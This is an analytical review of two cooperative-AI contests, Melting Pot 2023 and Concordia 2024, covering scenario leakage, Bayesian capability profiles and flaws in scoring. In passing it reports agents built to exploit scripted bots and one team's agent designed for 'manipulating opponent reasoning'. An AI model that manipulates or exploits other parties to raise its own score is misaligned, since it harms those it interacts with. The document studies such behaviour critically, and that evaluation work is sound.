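The organisers of the next contest, which used language-model agents, adopted the stricter condition. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) limit the test to settings where an agent does well "if (and only if)" it takes opportunities for mutual gain. They score the test by the share of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies.

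The 2023 teams did nothing improper. Agapiou and colleagues had written that "anything goes" in training, as long as nobody trained on the test set, because a rigorous evaluation would apply the same standard to all agents. That policy relies entirely on the evaluation, and the 2023 evaluation did not measure how well the strangers the agents played with did.

### How unfamiliar were the strangers?

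The organisers describe the final as a zero-shot test, in which agents play with others they have not practised against. In the original protocol, Leibo and colleagues gave the learning algorithms access to the games but never to the bots. The contest was less strict, since teams could train with the public bots and saw practice scores on 12 of the final's 51 scenarios.

Teams may not have known that their practice scores came from part of the final test. AIcrowd told them that the scores came from "a new set of validation scenarios" with the same distribution as the final ones. But according to Trivedi and colleagues, the 12 scenarios used for practice scores came from the final set itself. The organisers also found that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had anticipated, which they suggest may have helped teams win by excelling in only a few games.

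Knowledge of the bots influenced at least one strategy. Rookie's members wrote that the Prisoner's Dilemma encouraged defection because some of its bots retaliate only after a set number of defections. If a bot retaliates after the second defection, an agent can defect once without retaliation. The team could plan for this because the public scenarios included such bots.

There is also evidence that familiarity did not matter much. MeltingTeam trained with the public bots and found that they did not help significantly. The same number of teams scored above the best baseline in the practice phase and the final. If the teams' scores had come mainly from tuning on the 12 practice scenarios, some would probably have dropped below the baseline once the other 39 counted as well. The matching count is only weak evidence, because they may not have been the same teams both times.

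A better check would be to compare each team's scores on the 12 practice scenarios with its scores on the other 39. The organisers do not report this comparison, but Tešić and colleagues have published the contest data, so anyone who knows which 12 scenarios the practice phase used could make it.

Even the other 39 scenarios were variations on the public ones, so a rule written for a known type of bot would often still apply. The final is therefore better evidence that agents could handle new versions of known types of bot than that they could handle a kind of player their designers had not anticipated.

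### Was the contest a success?

The organisers judged the contest a success, and their judgement is partly justified. The ranking held when they left out the best and worst episodes, so lucky episodes do not explain the order of the teams. However, this check does not remove unusual games, so a team that dominated one game in every episode would keep its advantage.

Entries that used learning also beat the best baseline, including ones based on cooperative reinforcement learning, reward shaping, and a combination of reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour. Some baselines came from strong research algorithms, and many teams improved on those algorithms' published results.

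The teamwork among focal agents was also an achievement. Some groups divided up the work within the first few dozen steps without exchanging messages, which is part of what the organisers wanted in resident mode. But this is easier than cooperating with strangers, because agents running the same program follow the same rules.

Trivedi and colleagues also cite the scores above the baseline as evidence of progress towards "more cooperatively intelligent agents". The scores alone cannot show this, because an agent can raise its focal return either by cooperating with strangers or by exploiting them. They would also need to show that the bots did at least as well with the top entries as with the old baselines. They compare the bots' returns only among the contest teams, and the bots often did badly when playing with the high scorers.

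## How can cooperative ability be measured better than by score alone?

Since 2023, the contest's organisers and their collaborators have tried to improve on a single average score by estimating which separate abilities each entry had and by running a second contest with a different scoring system.

### Inferring abilities from scores

A capability profile is a statistical estimate of an entry's separate abilities. Researchers tag each scenario with the abilities it requires, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and check where the entry succeeds. If the entry scores low whenever a scenario requires reciprocity, it is probably weak at reciprocity.

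Averaging the scores for each tag would be misleading. Scenarios often have several tags, so a low average on the forgiveness scenarios might reflect something else they have in common. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Tešić and colleagues point out that a system scoring 30 per cent in one area and 80 per cent in another may have faced easier tasks in the second.

A measurement layout is a Bayesian model that tries to solve this by estimating all the abilities together. It starts with a rough assumption about each ability and revises it to fit the scores. Researchers test the model by checking how well it predicts scores left out of the fitting. They compare it with an "assessor", a model that predicts scores from the tags without estimating any abilities.

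### The 2024 profiles

Trivedi and colleagues used 16 tags to label the scenarios and published profiles of eight submissions. Each profile had eight abilities, but only four came from the tags: playing as a resident, playing as a visitor, defence and flexibility. The other four each corresponded to one of the games.

This layout compares each ability $a_k$ with the corresponding demand $d_k$:

$$\text{performance} \approx \varepsilon \prod_{k=1}^{8} \sigma(a_k - d_k)$$

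Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a noise term. Because the terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

Each submission had 51 scenario scores, ranging from 0 to 1. The organisers fitted the layout to 90 per cent of a submission's scores, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this three times. They compared its predictions with the submission's average score and with predictions from an assessor built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

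| Prediction method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Measurement layout | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost assessor | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Each error in the middle column is the mean over the eight rows of the error table in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The averages printed in that table (0.042, 0.025 and 0.012) differ from these means but rank the methods in the same order.

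The layout roughly halved the error of the plain average, but much of the gain came from team 11's weak submission, where the error fell from 0.120 to 0.012. Without that submission, the mean error is 0.046 for the plain average and 0.028 for the layout. XGBoost had the advantage of learning from all eight submissions at once, whereas the organisers fitted a separate layout to each.

The profiles showed differences that were not visible in the ranking. The winning entry was weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma but strong as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. Team 11 was weak at almost everything but was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest.

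However, these profiles are a poor measure of cooperation. An agent's "ability" at Clean Up is just its tendency to score well in that game, and defence and flexibility are as useful to an agent that exploits strangers as to one that helps them.

### The 2025 model

Tešić and colleagues tried to estimate prosocial abilities specifically. They used scores from 26 submissions on all 51 scenarios, averaged over blocks of five episodes. This gave most submissions 16 scores per scenario, or 816 in total. The other eight had played fewer episodes and had 204 scores each. They found no trend in scores from one episode to the next, so the averaging probably lost no important information.

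They then cut the 16 tags to seven. They removed partner choice and ostracism because these applied to exactly the same scenarios as time pressure, and sanctioning because it applied to the same ones as teaching. They dropped six more because scores were not lower in the scenarios that had them, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

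For each submission, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a single base chance $\rho$, which stands for how well the submission does when a demand is absent. In block $i$, the marker $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if demand $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each demand contributes

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1 - \delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

and the expected score is the product of all seven contributions:

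$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and the submission's ability at reciprocity is 0.5. Its expected score is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and $0.9^6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.27$ in a scenario that demands only reciprocity.

As the example shows, the base chance $\rho$ is not an expected score, because the model multiplies it by itself up to seven times. Small differences in $\rho$ therefore lead to large differences in expected score. The winning entry had a base chance of about 0.84 and one of team 11's entries had about 0.74. With no demands present, these give expected scores of 0.29 and 0.12.

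How much each demand changes the expected score depends on the ratio of $\theta_j$ to $\rho$. If they are equal, adding the demand does not change the expected score. If $\theta_j$ is half of $\rho$, adding the demand halves the expected score.

The model starts with every value of $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and with high values of $\rho$ more likely than low ones. It models the observed scores as scattered around $\Lambda_i$ according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and estimates the amount of scatter as another parameter.

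### What the reanalysis found

Higher-scoring submissions were better at some of the seven abilities, but not consistently. Some lower-scoring ones did clearly better at reciprocity and convention following, and some did better with prosocial newcomers. The winning entry and one of team 4's entries illustrate the contrast:

| Estimate | Winning entry | Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
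| Visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.59 |

According to the model, a demand for reciprocity halves the winning entry's expected score but leaves team 4's almost unchanged. Being a visitor raises the winner's expected score by about 16 per cent and cuts team 4's by over a third.

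Tešić and colleagues put most weight on the base chance, which was higher in the high-scoring submissions. Several trained entries had base chances similar to the hand-written winner's. The researchers take these estimates as evidence that the leading teams, with both trained and hand-written entries, did well mainly where prosocial ability was not needed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base chance affects the expected score in every scenario where at least one of the seven demands is absent. A submission with a high average will therefore tend to have a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that general competence could explain the pattern. An agent that navigates quickly and wastes few moves would have a high base chance without exploiting anyone. The winner's steep drop in reciprocity scenarios is better evidence of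 a specific weakness, because it is measured against the winner's own performance in other scenarios.

### How far to trust the profiles

The profiles' most serious limitation is that they still rely on focal return. A high "reciprocity" estimate shows that a submission earned a lot in scenarios tagged with reciprocity, but not that its agents returned favours. The winner's high visitor estimate could come from adapting to the local bots' habits or from taking advantage of them. The model does not include the bots' rewards, so it cannot distinguish the two.

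The way the researchers selected the tags may make this worse. If top entries scored well in a group of scenarios by exploiting the bots, the tag for those scenarios would probably fail the test for inclusion. Tešić and colleagues suggest that future work could reverse such tags and use them, but they judged the data too sparse to try.

There are several other problems:

- **Ambiguous labels.** Since time pressure, partner choice and ostracism apply to the same scenarios, the "time pressure" estimate could equally be an estimate of either of the others.
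- **Rare demands.** Some tags apply to only a handful of scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise. The winner's forgiveness estimate has a 94 per cent interval from 0.65 to 0.97. The submissions did not differ clearly in forgiveness, teaching or time pressure, and this may be why.
- **Weak predictions.** The layout predicted poorly for several submissions, and for a few of the weakest it did no better than a plain average. The researchers interpreted only profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. XGBoost and another flexible model, TabPFN, predicted slightly better.
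- **No allowance for the game.** If many of the reciprocity scenarios come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's low reciprocity estimate may largely reflect its habit of defecting in that one game.

The 2024 profiles included the games but almost no prosocial abilities, and the 2025 profiles did the reverse. A model with both would be more convincing, but Tešić and colleagues say they did not have enough data to fit one.

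The prediction test was also easier than it might appear. The researchers fitted the model to 80 per cent of the blocks and tested it on the rest, dividing the data by block, not by scenario. (The 653 blocks used for fitting do not divide into complete sets of 16.) Most of the test blocks therefore probably came from scenarios the model had already been fitted to. The results show that the tags capture real differences between the 51 scenarios, but are only weak evidence that a profile would predict scores in a new one.

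### The Concordia Contest

The successor to the Melting Pot Contest ran at NeurIPS 2024 and replaced grid worlds with conversation. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind software framework in which agents write what they want to say or do in ordinary English. A "game master" then decides what happens, much as in a tabletop role-playing game.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page reports 197 participants and 878 attempted submissions. Twenty-five teams reached the final evaluation, and 15 of them beat the best baseline.

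Smith and colleagues, who reported the results in December 2025, describe five games:

- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends try to agree on a pub.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play a series of small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each team submitted one agent, which was code that controlled what a language model remembered and what it was asked. The organisers gave every team the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences between entries came from the teams' designs, not their budgets.

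To test generalization, the organisers ran the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with new settings, different numbers of players and unfamiliar bots. The scenarios again included resident and visitor modes. The five best entries and a baseline called the "rational agent" then played with one another. This was a stronger test of how agents handled unfamiliar players, because teams could not practise with their rivals' final agents.

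In this last round, In2AI Megamind, the entry that had come first in the held-out scenarios, finished last of the six, below the baseline. Taehun Cha of Korea University rose from fourth to first. So an agent that does well with the organisers' bots may do badly with other teams' agents.

### Did effects on other players count?

Smith and colleagues' general protocol uses the share of cooperating players as the score, but the contest ranked agents by their own returns, so effects on other players did not count directly. As in 2023, the organisers relied on scenario design to reward cooperation.

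The contest's stricter condition, that an agent should do well only through mutual gain, may not have held in every scenario. Smith and colleagues write that defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own performance, and that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Some scenarios included uncooperative bots to test whether agents could protect themselves.

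At least one team designed its agent to exploit others. The team described its method as "manipulating opponent reasoning" by repeating other players' stated actions in altered form. Cha's winning agent instead looked for common ground between the players while considering its own expected profit.

Two teams built agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves, as several Melting Pot teams had done. These agents ranked 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline. Recognising copies of themselves was not enough to win, though the agents may have ranked low for other reasons.

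The organisers also used a language model to rate traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness from 1 to 5 based on the agents' logs, though these ratings did not affect the ranking. They report that the ratings correlated with returns and that cooperative behaviour often went with better performance, which is some evidence that the scoring rewarded cooperation. However, some participants complained that the ranking did not always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

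### What the second contest found

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9.

Fifteen entries ranked above the rational agent baseline, but only five beat it by a statistically clear margin. The other ten may have been no better.

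Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour had lower expected scores, with each demand reducing the score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the capability profiles, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final one, which suggests overfitting to the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues also attribute many failures, such as losing track of the task, to the language model. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence of what larger or later models could do.

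### Which lessons did the organisers apply?

The organisers prevented a strong result in one game from dominating a team's ranking by using Elo, the chess rating system. Elo counts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, so a huge margin in one scenario earns no more than a narrow one. They also recalculated the ranking with several voting methods. Cha's agent ranked between second and 13th in the held-out scenarios, depending on the method, but first in the final round under every method they tried.

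They made hand-written strategies harder to use but did not ban them. A programmer can write a rule for every kind of square on a grid, but writing one for everything a merchant might say is much harder.

Smith and colleagues did not adopt the proposal to score entries on several measures of social welfare, and the Concordia ranking has no equivalent of background return. They wanted to avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's, a long-standing problem in economics. But they could have reported how the bots fared with each agent without adding different players' welfare together.

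The capability profiles improved in two ways. The organisers chose the tags while designing the games, before seeing any results, and the model accounted for differences between games. However, they kept only the tags that were associated with lower scores.

Overlapping tags also remained a problem. In the report's description of the games, only the pub game is tagged with coordination, hidden information and social networks, while every game except haggling is tagged with persuasion. If the scenarios inherited these tags unchanged, the profiles cannot separate skill at coordination from skill at the pub game, and the "persuasion" that distinguished the best agents may partly be skill at the games other than haggling.
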